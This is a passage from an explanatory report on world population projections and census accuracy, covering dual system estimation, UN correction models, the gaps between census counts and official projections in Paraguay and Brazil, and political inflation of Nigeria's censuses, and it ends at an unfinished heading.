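At replacement fertility, women would have about 4 billion children over those thirty years. A shortfall of 0.9 billion is more than a fifth of that, so world fertility would have to average about 1.7 births per woman. To reach that average by falling steadily from today's level of about 2.2, it would have to drop to about 1.2 or 1.3 by the mid-2050s. Vollset and colleagues do not project it below 1.66 even in 2100.

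This is roughly the world Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick describe. In the conclusion Sawyer reproduces, they expect that probably only very religious societies will sustain a fertility rate of 1.8. But a peak in 2056 also requires sub-Saharan Africa to reach similarly low fertility within about a generation, which no large high-fertility region has done. The other way to get 9.0 billion is for today's population to be smaller than the UN estimates.

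The forecast will be testable fairly soon. World population was about 8.3 billion in 2026, so under the forecast only 0.7 billion more people would be added before 2056. A straight-line decline in yearly growth from 70 million to zero would add more than 1 billion. Growth would therefore have to drop quickly at first and perhaps halve by the mid-2030s. Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Fernández-Villaverde argues the number of births has probably already peaked. Even so, momentum makes such a drop in growth difficult, because the large generations already born will be having children for decades.

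A peak in the 2060s is easier to reach. If fertility falls steadily from its 2017 level to 2.1 births per woman in 2034, IHME's forecast implies a rate of about 2.26 in 2024. That is almost exactly the UN's estimate for that year, so the two forecasts differ only in later years.

### Projections to 2300

In November 2026, Samir KC of IIASA extended the Wittgenstein scenarios to 2300 because planning for sea-level rise and long-lived infrastructure requires population figures well beyond 2100. In his middle scenario, fertility everywhere converges to 1.75 births per woman. Each generation is then about a sixth smaller than the one before, and world population falls by 58 per cent after 2100, to about 4.2 billion.

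The fertility assumption matters much more after 2100 than before. Across four of the Wittgenstein scenarios, the highest population in 2100 is 1.6 times the lowest. By 2300 it is 16 times the lowest, with about 1 billion people in the two smallest scenarios and more than 15 billion in the largest. Even in the middle scenario, 23 countries, home to 28 per cent of the world's people in 2100, reach their peak populations after that year.

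A study in the *International Journal of Forecasting* gives a median projection of 11.1 billion people in 2100 and 7.5 billion in 2300, according to Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*. Its fertility rates also settle below replacement, but at a different level in each country and only around 2250. Its total is about a tenth higher than KC's in 2100 and almost 80 per cent higher in 2300, so most of the difference arises after 2100, when the UN's projections end.

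## What a second count reveals about census errors

The projections compared so far start from nearly the same headcount, which in most countries is based on a census. Statisticians have two main ways to check a census, according to a manual that the U.S. Census Bureau wrote for developing countries. They can count a sample of areas again, or estimate from births, deaths and migration how many people the census should have found. A second count works well when a census has missed people, but it can fail badly when a census includes people who do not exist, unless someone looks for them.

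### Counting the same people twice

In a post-enumeration survey, the statistical office picks a sample of census areas and sends interviewers to list everyone there again. Clerks and computers match the two lists person by person, and interviewers go back to settle doubtful cases. The U.S. Census Bureau has run such a survey after every census since 1980, as Mulry and Mule explain in *Advances in the Use of Capture-Recapture Methodology*. The estimate comes from one formula:

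true population = census count × survey count ÷ people found in both

Suppose the census lists 900 people in a sampled area, the survey lists 880, and 800 people are on both lists. The formula gives a population of 900 × 880 ÷ 800 = 990. The census found 800 of the 880 people in the survey, or 91 per cent. If it found the same share of everyone else, its 900 people are 91 per cent of the population. The census therefore missed 90 people, a net enumeration error of 9 per cent. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

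The two lists together contain 980 people, with 800 on both, 100 only in the census and 80 only in the survey. The formula estimates that another 10 people are on neither list. That estimate is right only if people the census missed were no more likely than others to be missed by the survey.

In practice, the census and the survey often miss the same people. A migrant without papers who avoids the census will probably avoid the survey too. If 40 people were on neither list, the true population would be 1,020 and the census would have missed 12 per cent, but the formula would still give 9 per cent.

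Interviewers can cause the same problem. If they carry the census forms with them, or worked on the census themselves, they will tend to find the people already listed. An interviewer who simply copied the 900 names would produce 900 matches, and the census would look perfect. *Method protocol for the evaluation of census population data* (Johnson, Spoorenberg and colleagues, 2022), the UN's guide to correcting censuses, therefore requires an independent survey that starts only after all census forms are in.

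Mistakes in matching push the estimate up instead. If clerks fail to match 20 of the 800 people because of misspelt names or changed addresses, the formula gives 1,015, and the apparent undercount rises from 9 to 11 per cent.

### Invented people

Now suppose that 100 of the 900 people in the census are invented and the true population is still 990. The survey finds 880 real people as before, which is eight in nine. It therefore finds about 711 of the 800 real people in the census and none of the invented ones. The formula gives

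900 × 880 ÷ 711 ≈ 1,114.

The estimate is 124 too high because the calculation counts the 100 invented people as real people whom the survey missed. In general, if a share f of census entries is false and nobody looks for the false ones, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). Here f is one in nine, so the estimate is 12.5 per cent too high.

False entries should be subtracted first, as *Insights from the World Population Prospects* (Gerland 2025) does in defining the UN's measure. In the example, 800 × 880 ÷ 711 gives 990 again. To find the false entries, survey staff have to check whether each census record that matches nobody in the survey belongs to a real person who lived there on census day and appears only once.

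Most false entries are honest mistakes, such as counting a baby born after census day (UN Statistics Division training slides, 2013), and staff can find these fairly easily. Deliberate padding is harder to find, because an official who added names to the list can also vouch for them, and a household that claimed extra members once can claim them again.

Dunne (2020) describes trimmed dual system estimation, a method for lists that contain errors. Statisticians remove the most suspicious records and repeat the calculation. Removing 50 of the invented people lowers the estimate from 1,114 to 1,052, while removing 50 real people at random leaves it about the same. Statisticians can therefore keep trimming until the estimate stops falling, but they need some way to tell which records look suspicious.

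### Checking against births, deaths and migration

The other check, demographic analysis, needs no second visit. Demographers update an earlier census with the balancing equation and compare the result with the new count.

Comparing age groups makes this check more precise. People aged 20 to 29 in one census are the survivors of those aged 10 to 19 in the census ten years before, plus or minus migrants. If a country counted 2.0 million people aged 10 to 19 in 2010 and 2.3 million aged 20 to 29 in 2020, and few immigrants arrived, at least one of the censuses is wrong.

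Demographic analysis can detect invented people as well as missed ones, which is its main advantage over a survey that only looks for omissions. But it mostly detects changes in the error between censuses. If officials inflate every age group by 10 per cent in both censuses, the ages fit together as well as they would in two accurate counts. Complete birth registration would expose the inflation, because the census would show more children than had been born. Without good registration this test fails, because births have to be calculated from the number of women in the census, which is inflated too.

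Demographic analysis is especially useful for young children, whom parents and other relatives often leave out when they describe the household. Johnson and colleagues note that the same people may leave them out again in the survey. Demographers can instead calculate how many children the women in the census should have, given recent birth and death rates.

### Three results

The 2020 United States census had a very small net error but many individual errors. The Census Bureau's survey estimated a net undercount of 0.24 per cent, or about 0.8 million people, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the census missed 18.8 million people. It also included about 7.2 million wrong entries and 10.9 million people whom the Bureau had added statistically for addresses without usable answers, which together offset nearly all of the omissions.

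The errors also differed between groups. The census undercounted Hispanic residents by 5.0 per cent and Black residents by 3.3 per cent, and overcounted non-Hispanic white residents by 1.6 per cent. For children under five, the survey found an undercount of 2.8 per cent, while demographic analysis found one of 5.4 per cent. This gap fits the argument that surveys miss children too.

India's survey after its 2011 census found that the count had missed 23 people in every 1,000. That is a good result for a poor country, but the census still missed about 28 million people, more than the population of Australia.

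Statistics South Africa's *Post-enumeration Survey (PES) 2022* estimated that the country's 2022 census missed 31 per cent of the population, the highest undercount any country has reported. Enumerators therefore recorded only about 43 million of the published total of 62.03 million people, and the agency added the other 19 million based on the survey. The undercount was 72 per cent among Indian South Africans and 62 per cent among white South Africans, so each Indian person counted represents about 3.6 people in the published figures.

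The survey covered around 0.6 per cent of roughly 130,000 census areas, according to a presentation published by the South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC, 2024). That is about 780 areas with some 350,000 residents. From this small sample, the statisticians had to estimate separate corrections by province, type of area, population group, sex and broad age group. A change of one percentage point in the undercount moves the national total by about 0.9 million people.

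The survey was also late, taking place in the second half of 2022 after fieldwork ran on past the February census date. By then some people had moved, died or forgotten where they had been in February. Such delays make matching harder, and failed matches raise the estimate.

Tom Moultrie and Rob Dorrington, demographers at the University of Cape Town, compared the total from South Africa's 2022 census with a demographic reconstruction of the population. In their technical report for the SAMRC, they concluded that the total might be about 1 million too high. They also found an implausible age profile among migrants, and local results that were less coherent for smaller areas. In the University of Cape Town's *UCT demographers highlight serious concerns with 2022 South African census data* (2024), Moultrie calls the census data "unfit for purpose" and advises extreme caution in using them.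 He also thinks the survey's sample was probably too small, according to allAfrica's *There are serious concerns about the reliability of the census data*.

The statistical office rejected the criticism. In *Response to Moultrie and Dorrington (2024)*, Mkhatha, Djolov and Iturralde (2024) call it misleading to suggest that the balancing equation gives better estimates than the census, and note that the office has consistently used post-enumeration surveys. That consistency is a weak defence, because no earlier survey had to correct for an undercount of this size. But the reconstruction depends on migration estimates, and an error of 100,000 a year in net migration would also produce a gap of 1 million over the ten years since the previous census.

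The dispute over the national total is about whether the census missed 31 or 30 per cent of the population. That difference changes the total by less than 2 per cent, which is an ordinary error for a census. The local figures are much less certain, and local governments' funding may depend on them.

### How the UN corrects censuses

Many countries publish census figures without correcting them, or only smooth the age data, according to Gerland. The UN Population Division therefore makes its own corrections. Of the 1,910 censuses used in the 2024 edition, 320 had results from a post-enumeration survey and 120 had some demographic evaluation, so at least three quarters had neither.

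For the rest, the Division predicts the error with a model fitted to the censuses that have been checked. For one census, it is:

E = β₀ + β₁ × PES + β₂ × m + β₃ × w + β₄ × log(y) + β₅ × log(q) + u + v + r + ε

E is the net census error, which the UN records as negative for an undercount. PES is 1 if the evidence comes from a survey and 0 if it comes from demographic analysis. m and w are men's and women's average years of schooling, y is income per person averaged over recent years, and q is the share of children who die before age five. The β values are constants that the Division estimates from the data. u, v and r are typical departures for the country, its sub-region and its region, and ε is what remains unexplained. For a country that has never run a survey, the model predicts the error from schooling, income, child mortality and part of the world.

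The UN Population Division divides the census count by 1 + E, where E is the predicted error. If a census counts 100 million people and the model predicts an error of −4 per cent, the corrected total is 100 ÷ 0.96 = 104.2 million. Other models, fitted to far fewer censuses, distribute the error by sex and age. If the national error is −3 per cent and the census covers men aged 35 better than average by 1 percentage point, the Division corrects their number for an error of −2 per cent.

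The analysts then smooth out "heaping", the tendency of people to report round ages. By the index that Johnson and colleagues use, at least 35 per cent of women seem to have given a wrong age in Morocco's 1971 census, compared with 6 per cent in 2004. Finally, the analysts add children the census missed. If a national office has already corrected its census for undercounting, as South Africa's did, the Division does not apply the survey correction again.

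Gerland's figures for Egypt show how much these steps can add.

| Egypt's census | Assumed undercount | Added by correcting it | Added once missing children are included | UN estimate compared with the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 5.9% | 6.3% | 10.0% | +9.6% |
| 1996 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 8.6% | +13.9% |
| 2006 | 5.8% | 6.1% | 11.2% | +14.5% |
| 2017 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% | +8.9% |

The UN's final figure can be well above even the corrected census, because analysts also reconcile the census with other data. Egypt's 2017 census counted about 95 million people. The UN's estimate is more than 8 million higher, and the assumed undercount explains less than half of that difference. The evidence for the rest may be good, but the size of the census correction alone understates how far the UN's estimate is from the count.

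### Can the model correct deliberate inflation?

The model is a reasonable way to correct for people whom a poor or badly organised census missed, but it cannot correct for a government that invents people, for instance because seats or revenue depend on the count. This is because Johnson and colleagues designed it to find general patterns that are "not specific to a particular census operation", and inventing people is specific to an operation.

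Suppose a country has 100 million people. Its census finds 95 million of them, and officials add 15 million who do not exist, so the published count is 110 million. People have few years of schooling and child mortality is high, so the model predicts an undercount of 5 per cent, which matches the share of real people the census missed. The Division would raise 110 million to 115.8 million. If the invented people include women, the step for missing children also adds children who do not exist.

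The sample makes this worse because the model is trained only on censuses that someone has checked, and a government that pads its count has little reason to pay for a check or publish the result. Rwanda has run post-enumeration surveys to check its censuses since 1991, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Rwanda Fourth Population and Housing Census* (2012). In Pakistan, the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics' *Post enumeration survey in census* (2021) was still making the case for such surveys.

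The Division also guards against census errors by reconciling each census with earlier and later ones and with outside records. But school, vaccination and voter records set only a lower limit, so they can show that a census counted too few people but seldom that it counted too many. There is also some diplomatic pressure, as member states have asked international organisations to base their estimates on national data. The UN Population Division's *Census counts, undercounts and population estimates* reports this request but urges users not to take such data at face value.

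Nigeria is the most important test. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024, Data Sources* (2024) lists Nigeria's censuses of 1963, 1991 and 2006 as "adjusted for under/over count", for age heaping and for missing children, but doesn't give the sizes of the adjustments. They can be roughly inferred by comparing the census totals in Nwogu and Okoro's *Adjustment of reported populations in Nigeria censuses using mathematical methods* with the World Bank's yearly series in FRED's *Population, Total for Nigeria*, whose 2024 figure is the same as the UN's.

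| | Census count (millions) | World Bank series (millions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 55.7 | 48.0 | −14% |
| 1991 | 89.0 | 99.7 | +12% |
| 2006 | 140.4 | 149.1 | +6% |

The censuses took place some months before or after the middle of the year, which changes these differences by about one percentage point.

The three counts cannot all be right. They imply that the population grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1963 to 1991 and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1991 to 2006. Nothing known about Nigerian births and deaths would explain such a jump. In the UN's adjusted series, the population grows by 2.6 per cent a year in the first period and 2.7 per cent in the second. The UN evidently treated the 1963 census as a large overcount and the other two as undercounts.

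So the UN can correct an inflated census, at least when later censuses contradict it. The 14 per cent cut must come largely from the reconciliation, because the model predicts mostly undercounts for countries like Nigeria.

The reconciliation shows that the counts disagree, but not which of them is wrong. At 2.6 per cent growth, the 1963 count implies about 115 million people in 1991, and the 1991 count implies about 43 million in 1963. The UN chose estimates between these two growth paths. If the 1991 census was close to the truth, the UN's figures for all three years are too high.

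The 2006 census matters most because Nigeria has not held one since, so there is no later count to check it against. The official estimates through 2022, which the UN also used, presumably start from it. If officials inflated the 2006 count by 10 per cent, the true population that year was about 128 million, and the UN's figure for 2006 is 17 per cent too high. If the population then grew at the rate the UN estimates, Nigeria would have had about 199 million people in 2024 instead of the UN's 232.7 million.

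## New censuses that contradicted the official figure

Paraguay and Brazil both held a census in 2022, and each count was well below the official projection. Nigeria has not held a census since 2006, so its official figure has not been checked against a new count.

| Census | Figure expected beforehand (millions) | New count (millions) | Gap | Later estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay, 2022 | 7.45 | 6.11 | −18% | 6.76 |
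| Brazil, 2022 | 214.8 | 203.1 | −5.5% | 210.9 |
| Nigeria, 1991 | 123 | 89 | −28% | 99.7 |

The gap is the difference between the count and the expected figure, as a share of the expected figure. The later estimates come from the UN for Paraguay, the national statistics institute for Brazil and the World Bank for Nigeria. Each estimate lies between the expected figure and the count, so statisticians accepted neither number.

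A new census can fall short of the official estimate because the estimate was too high, because the census missed people, or because people left and nobody recorded it. If births were overestimated, the world total includes people who never existed. People the census missed still belong in the world total. Unrecorded emigrants live in another country, so the error mostly affects which country counts them rather than the world total.

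### Paraguay

Paraguay held its census on 9 November 2022. The next day Iván Ojeda, the director of the national statistics institute, acknowledged that coverage was incomplete, according to LatinNews' *PARAGUAY* (2022). The first results, released in August 2023, gave a population of 6,109,644, which was 1.34 million below the 7,453,695 projected in 2015, as MercoPress' *Paraguay's population below 2015 projections, census shows* (2023) reported. The gap is often rounded up to 1.4 million. "We will basically have to plan for a new Paraguay," the economy minister told reporters, according to the press report in Marginal Revolution's *Where did all the Paraguayans go?* (2023).

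The projection had a weak basis. The slides that present it, *Proyección de la Población por Sexo y Edad, según Departamento, 2000-2025*, report that the previous census, in 2012, counted just over 4.8 million people when it should have found about 6.4 million, missing 25.6 per cent of the population. The statisticians therefore used the 2012 census mainly to estimate rates of birth, death and migration. They started the projection from the 2002 census, corrected for the people it had missed, so the 2022 count in effect tested twenty years of assumptions.

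Migration was the weakest of these assumptions. The 2012 census asked households whether any member had moved abroad for good in the previous five years, so it missed households that had left entirely. The statisticians assumed that the emigration rate had been slightly lower in earlier decades and that net migration would approach zero by 2025. Their yearly figures add up to a net loss of about 170,000 people between 2001 and 2022. Norma Medina, a Paraguayan official quoted in the same press report, says nearly half a million have left since the turn of the millennium. The difference of about 330,000 explains about a quarter of the gap, or less if many people also moved to Paraguay. Many of the emigrants were young women who took jobs as nurses and nannies in Spain and Argentina, so the country also lost the children they would have had there.

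That leaves about 1 million people unexplained. Ojeda also pointed to falling fertility, but fewer births alone can hardly explain the rest, because actual births would have to have been about a third below the roughly 2.9 million projected over the twenty years. Worldometer's *Paraguay Population* gives the UN's estimate of Paraguay's fertility in 2022 as 2.44 births per woman, slightly above the 2.36 in the projection.

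The projection's starting population may also have been too high. It was 5.48 million in 2002, 6 per cent more than that year's census counted. If this upward correction was entirely a mistake, it would account for about 440,000 of the missing people by 2022. But a 6 per cent correction is ordinary for a country at Paraguay's level of development, so at least part of it was probably right.

The remaining possibility is that the 2022 census missed many people. The final figure of 6,109,903 already includes an adjustment for this, according to City Population, a website that compiles census results, but the adjustment may be too small. The UN's 2024 edition, published eleven months after the first census results, still puts Paraguay's mid-2022 population at 6.76 million, the figure in FRED's *Population, Total for Paraguay*. The UN seems to think the adjustment is too small, or had not yet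 taken the census into account. If the UN's figure is right, the old projection was about 690,000 too high and the census figure was about 650,000 too low, so each error explains about half of the gap.

### Brazil, where all three causes were at work

Brazil has better records than Paraguay, so the gap between its census and its projected population is easier to break down. The Brazilian Institute of Geography and Statistics (IBGE) published a census total of 203,080,756 for 2022. The Buenos Aires Times article *Brazil's census reveals population of 203 million, 10 million fewer than expected* compared this with a projection of 213.3 million, but that projection was for July 2021. IBGE had projected 214.8 million for July 2022, so the gap was 11.7 million.

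Most of these people exist, but the census missed them. Enumerators recorded only 195.1 million people, and IBGE added 8.0 million statistically for occupied homes where nobody gave an interview. *IBGE releases coverage analysis of the Post-Enumeration Survey* (Belandi, 2024) reports that IBGE's second count of sample areas found a net error of 8.3 per cent in the 195.1 million. That implies a true population of 211 to 213 million, depending on whether the rate is a share of the people counted or of the true population. The error was 10.8 per cent in the state of São Paulo and 15.5 per cent in Rio de Janeiro, and it tended to be higher in larger cities. IBGE's coordinator blamed the difficulty of reaching people in slums, wealthy gated developments and single-person homes.

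IBGE also checked the census against earlier ones, as IBGE's *Projeções da População* (2024) explains. Its demographers moved the 2000 census forward and the 2022 census backward to 1 July 2010, using births, deaths and migration, and compared both with the 2010 census. They then chose the best source for each age group:

- For children under 10 they used birth and death records.
- For ages 10 to 19, and for people aged 55 or over, they used the 2010 census.
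- For ages 20 to 54 they took the average of the three censuses.

The national result was very close to what the second count implied. Both use the 2022 census, so they are not fully independent. But one relies mainly on birth and death records and older censuses, and the other on new fieldwork, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. IBGE averaged the two for most ages and carried the population forward again. The resulting figure for 2022 is 210.9 million, according to Diário do Noroeste, or 3.9 per cent more than the census total.

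On that figure, the census total was 7.8 million too low, which explains two thirds of the gap. The old projection was too high by the other 3.9 million, partly because people had left. IBGE now estimates migration from the border police's records of entries and exits, which begin in 2010, and puts the net loss at about 441,000 people in 2010 and 376,000 in 2011. Earlier research had found net migration close to zero in the 2000s. If the old projection assumed that this would continue, those two years explain about a fifth of the 3.9 million. Emigration in later years, fewer births than expected and deaths in the pandemic presumably explain the rest. IBGE made its two previous sets of projections in 2013 and 2018, before the pandemic.

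IBGE's estimate for 2024 is 212.6 million, 4.7 per cent more than the census total two years earlier. The National Confederation of Municipalities argued that such fast growth casts doubt on both figures. Most of the increase, however, comes from IBGE's correction of the 2022 figure to 210.9 million, and the 2024 estimate is only 0.8 per cent higher than that. The confederation also has a financial interest, because the federal government distributes money among municipalities largely on the basis of IBGE's population estimates. Still, it is confusing that Brazil has two official figures for 2022 that differ by 7.8 million people.

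The correction also varies a lot between states. It is 3.9 per cent nationally, but 1.9 per cent in Mato Grosso, 7.2 per cent in Rio de Janeiro and 9.7 per cent in Rondônia.

### Are gaps this large typical?

The gaps between the three censuses in the table and the official figures are probably not typical. Governments held 2,025 censuses between 1950 and 2023, according to the UN Population Division, and those that reach foreign newspapers are mostly the ones with surprising results. The three are therefore not a random sample, and their average gap is a poor guide to the errors in other countries' official figures. The National Research Council's estimate of an average error of 2 to 3 per cent in starting populations is a better one.

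The two South American censuses also came after unusually long intervals. The pandemic delayed Brazil's by two years, and Paraguay's came twenty years after the last one that its statisticians trusted as a starting point. More generally, most censuses miss more people than they wrongly include, while official estimates often start from a figure that already corrects for this. A new count will then tend to be lower than the estimate even if the estimate is exactly right. Uruguay's statistics institute concluded that its 2023 census had missed 10.3 per cent of the population, according to El Cronista, so the uncorrected count would have been about a tenth lower than a perfect estimate.

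Counts can also match or exceed the estimate, as South Africa's corrected count for 2022 and China's 1953 census did. Paraguay's census of indigenous people, held alongside the main one in 2022, counted 140,206, 20 per cent more than in 2012. Officials attributed the rise chiefly to better data collection, so most of it corrected an undercount in 2012.

Where immigration drives growth, the official figure could be too high or too low. Before Peru's 2025 census, its statistics institute projected a population of 34.35 million and put growth since 2017 at 1.2 per cent a year, mainly because of arrivals from Venezuela (INEI's *Population of Peru will exceed 39 million in 2050* (2025)). If the institute had overestimated net arrivals by 100,000 a year, the projection would be about 800,000 too high, or a little over 2 per cent.

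### How a small error in growth adds up

The gap in Paraguay looks enormous, but it takes only a modest error in the yearly growth rate to produce one. From 2002 to 2022, the projection had the population growing by about 1.5 per cent a year. Growth from the same starting figure to the 2022 count is about 0.5 per cent a year. The difference is one percentage point, and over twenty years it compounds to

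1.01²⁰ = 1.22,

so the projection ended up 22 per cent above the count. (The table at the start of the section has 18 per cent because it divides the same gap by the larger number.)

If the assumed growth rate is too high by d every year for n years, the estimate will be too high by a fraction of roughly (1 + d)ⁿ − 1.

| Growth rate too high by | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
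|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 percentage points | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 1 percentage point | 10% | 22% | 49% |

This happens only if the error persists in one direction. If growth estimates are too high in some years and too low in others, much of the error cancels out.

Overestimating annual population growth by a full percentage point for decades is a large error for a country where few people migrate. It means adding 10 too many people a year for every 1,000 inhabitants. In a country with 35 births per 1,000 people, births would have to be overestimated by more than a quarter. An error of half a point could arise more easily, from overestimating births by about a seventh or from a mixture of smaller errors in births, deaths and migration.

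An error in the starting figure multiplies the error in growth, so the combined error can be alarming even when neither is by itself. If the last census was 10 per cent too high and growth has been overestimated by half a percentage point a year for twenty years, the estimate is now about 1.22 times the true population (1.10 × 1.105).

Nigeria's 1991 census counted 28 per cent fewer people than forecasters had expected, and the UN later cut its projection for the country by the same proportion. In 1990 it projected that Nigeria would have 281 million people in 2025, according to Salisbury in *Why Governments Can't Count*. In 2000 it projected 203 million. The lower starting figure reduced the projection, although changes in assumed fertility must also have played a part. By 2010 the projection had risen to 230 million.

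### Countries with no recent census

When a country goes decades without a census, errors in its estimated population growth can accumulate uncorrected. In July 2024 the UN Population Division listed 23 countries whose latest available census data were from before 2009.

| Date of the latest census data | Countries |
|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Lebanon (1932), Afghanistan (1979) |
| 1980s | Democratic Republic of the Congo (1984), Eritrea (1984), Somalia (1987), Uzbekistan (1989) |
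| 1990s | Iraq (1997) |
| 2000 to 2004 | Ukraine (2001), Haiti (2003), Syria (2004), Yemen (2004) |
| 2005 to 2006 | Cameroon (2005), Nicaragua (2005), United Arab Emirates (2005), Libya (2006), Nigeria (2006) |
| 2007 to 2008 | El Salvador (2007), Ethiopia (2007), Algeria (2008), Burundi (2008), North Korea (2008), South Sudan (2008), Sudan (2008) |

The dates refer to data the Division could use, so a country on the list may have held a census whose results the Division had not received. Eleven of the 23 countries are in Africa, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to Salisbury, over half of all Africans live in a country that has had no census since 2009.

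If the UN has overestimated Nigeria's growth by half a percentage point a year since 2006, its figure of 232.7 million for 2024 is about 20 million too high, even if the 2006 census was accurate. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the same error since 1984 would make today's estimate of some 100 million 22 per cent too high, an excess of about 18 million people. The UN could equally have underestimated growth, in which case both populations would be larger than it estimates.

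Among the countries on the list, a missing census matters less where officials register nearly all births and deaths and track migration. In Nigeria, only 43 per cent of births in 2021 were registered, according to an estimate that Salisbury cites, so demographers depend on household surveys for the growth rate. The largest such programme, the Demographic and Health Surveys, has supplied between 25 and 40 per cent of the inputs to the UN's fertility estimates since 1985. In February 2025 it lost its main American contract, worth $250 million, which would have funded surveys in more than 50 countries until 2030.

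The UN can also compare its figures with a country's official estimates, and it did so more often than before when estimating migration for the 2024 edition. This is useful if the national office has a good population register. But if the office has only projected forward from an old census, as Paraguay's did, the UN's figure can contain the same error, and agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

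A new census in one of these countries would not necessarily show how accurate the old estimate was. Less than 2 per cent of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's roads are paved, and conflict in the east has displaced 5.6 million people, so enumerators would probably miss many of them. After forty years without a count, even a large gap between the census and the old estimate could come from errors in either or both, and the country has few of the records that Brazil used to tell these errors apart.

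## Political incentives to inflate or hide people

Nigeria has gone twenty years without a census for political as well as practical reasons. Local leaders gain from a high count where seats in parliament and public money are allocated by population, and those who benefited from the last census have reason to fear the next. Under other rules, officials and families gain from reporting too few people.

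### Sharing money by headcount

Suppose three states have 10 million people each and share a $900 million fund in proportion to population, so each receives $300 million. If one state claims 13 million people, its share rises to 13/33 of the fund, or about $355 million, and the other two receive about $273 million each. They can recover the loss by claiming 13 million as well. Each state then receives $300 million again, but the national total is 39 million, which is 30 per cent too high.

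A state that reports honestly while the other two inflate gets only 10 ÷ 36 of the fund, or 28 per cent. Each state therefore gets more money by inflating its count, whatever the others do, unless someone checks the figures and punishes false ones.

If s is a state's true share of the population and it multiplies its count by g while the others report honestly, then

new share = g × s ÷ (1 + (g − 1) × s)

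and the national total rises by a fraction (g − 1) × s. A state with a third of the people that claims 30 per cent too many gains 18 per cent more money and adds 10 per cent to the national total. A district with 1 per cent of the people that does the same gains almost 30 per cent and adds only 0.3 per cent. Small places thus have the most to gain in proportion, and one of them alone hardly affects the national figure. Several hundred inflating at once would affect it a lot.

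### Nigeria's censuses of 1962 and 1963

The last colonial census, in 1952 and 1953, put 54 per cent of Nigerians in the Northern Region, and the constitution of 1954 gave the region half the seats in the federal parliament. Obono and Omoluabi (2014), in *Technical and political aspects of the 2006 Nigerian population and housing Census*, trace the rivalry over census figures to that allocation of seats. At independence in 1960, each main party drew its support from the dominant ethnic group of one region, so a party's strength depended largely on its region's headcount.

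Nigeria held its first census after independence in May 1962. Southern politicians had campaigned for a high count through schools, churches, mosques and the radio, according to Quartz's *The story of Nigeria's census figures became weaponized*. *Census Enumeration*, the National Population Commission's own history, gives the preliminary results as 22.0 million people in the North and 23.3 million in the rest of the country. In that count the North had less than half the population for the first time, and its ruling party could have lost its majority in parliament.

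Northern politicians rejected the figures. They had some grounds, because the count implied that the Eastern Region had grown by 71 per cent since 1953, or about 6 per cent a year. Prime Minister Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, who belonged to the Northern party, cancelled the results and ordered a second count.

*Contested Numbers* (Serra and Jerven, 2021) describes how Nigerian officials tried to make the second census harder to manipulate. It employed almost 150,000 enumerators and lasted four days in November 1963, to limit travel and double counting. An inspector from another region recorded the population alongside the local enumerator in a sample of areas. The census found 29.8 million people in the North, 35 per cent more than eighteen months earlier. No birth rate could produce that increase, so at least one of the two northern figures was badly wrong. Officials reduced the national total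 from 60.5 million to 55.7 million.

Officials also tested the count in each of more than 300 districts against an estimate from the district's 30 sample areas and a figure from a count of houses two weeks earlier. Only 57.5 per cent of the districts passed every test.

| Region | Districts failing at least one test | Districts failing all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 57% | 21% |
| Mid-Western | 47% | 20% |
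| Northern | 43% | 28% |

These results come from a press statement by Michael Okpara, the Eastern premier, who was trying to have the census thrown out. Okpara also alleged that northern officials knew the secret sample areas in advance, and that enumerators in some northern districts had recorded more than 900 people a day when 600 was thought to be the limit. The Northern premier, Ahmadu Bello, replied that the East had refused to lower the counts of its own failed districts. Bello also argued that enumerators who could not see women living in seclusion would count too few people, which is plausible only if the head of the household gave an honest number.

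The 1963 total is hard to defend. Country Studies' *Census History*, a Library of Congress text, calculates that it implies growth of 5.8 per cent a year since the colonial census. The text puts that census's undercount at 10 per cent or less, and even a 10 per cent undercount would imply growth of about 4.7 per cent a year. The UN now estimates the 1963 population at 48.0 million, which makes the accepted total 16 per cent too high. The cancelled 1962 total of 45.3 million was only a few per cent from the UN's figure, but it may have been close partly by luck, since its regional parts were as disputed as those of 1963.

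The Eastern Region sued the federal government in 1964 and lost. Planners used projections from the 1963 figures until the 1990s.

Serra and Jerven report that most scholars think Nigerian communities inflated their counts systematically. The National Population Commission nearly agreed in its report on the 2006 census, calling overcounting in earlier censuses "rampant throughout the country" but adding that those censuses also missed some settlements. The demographer Paul Olusanya argued in the 1980s that illiteracy and underdevelopment would have spoiled the data even without political rivalry. Poor administration can explain large errors, but it explains less well why the North's recorded population grew by a third in eighteen months, just after a count that threatened the region's majority.

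### The censuses that governments kept

| Census | Total (millions) | North's share | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–53 | 30.4 | 54% | used to allocate seats |
| 1962 | 45.3 | 49% | cancelled |
| 1963 | 55.7 | 54% | accepted after a lawsuit |
| 1973 | 79.8 | 64% | cancelled |
| 1991 | 89.0 | 53% | accepted |
| 2006 | 140.4 | 54% | accepted but contested |

Governments cancelled both censuses that would have shifted the balance between North and South, and kept those that left it unchanged. The share would be stable if the accepted counts were accurate, but also if both sides inflated theirs equally, as in the example of the three states.

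The military government that held Nigeria's 1973 census had added population to the formula for sharing oil revenue in 1969, so the count affected both revenue and legislative seats. The total was nearly 30 per cent too high by the UN's adjusted figures, which give a population of some 62 million in 1973, growing by about 2.6 per cent a year. A new military government cancelled the results in 1975.

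The 1991 census has the best reputation of Nigeria's counts. Akinyoade, Appiah and Asa (2017), in *Census-taking in Nigeria*, studied 140 years of counts and found nearly all of them grossly inadequate, but called 1991 "relatively acceptable". Obono and Omoluabi credit its small board. The government chose the eight members for professional merit and made them responsible for zones instead of their home states. Omoluabi was among the demographers who judged the census fairly accurate at the time, so the pair's favorable view is partly her own earlier judgment.

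There was also some manipulation in Nigeria's 1991 census. The first page of its form had room for nine people, and in some southern states every household reported exactly nine, according to PRB's *Objections Surface Over Nigerian Census Results* (2007). Some population experts suspected that officials had told communities what to report.

### How people could be added in 2006

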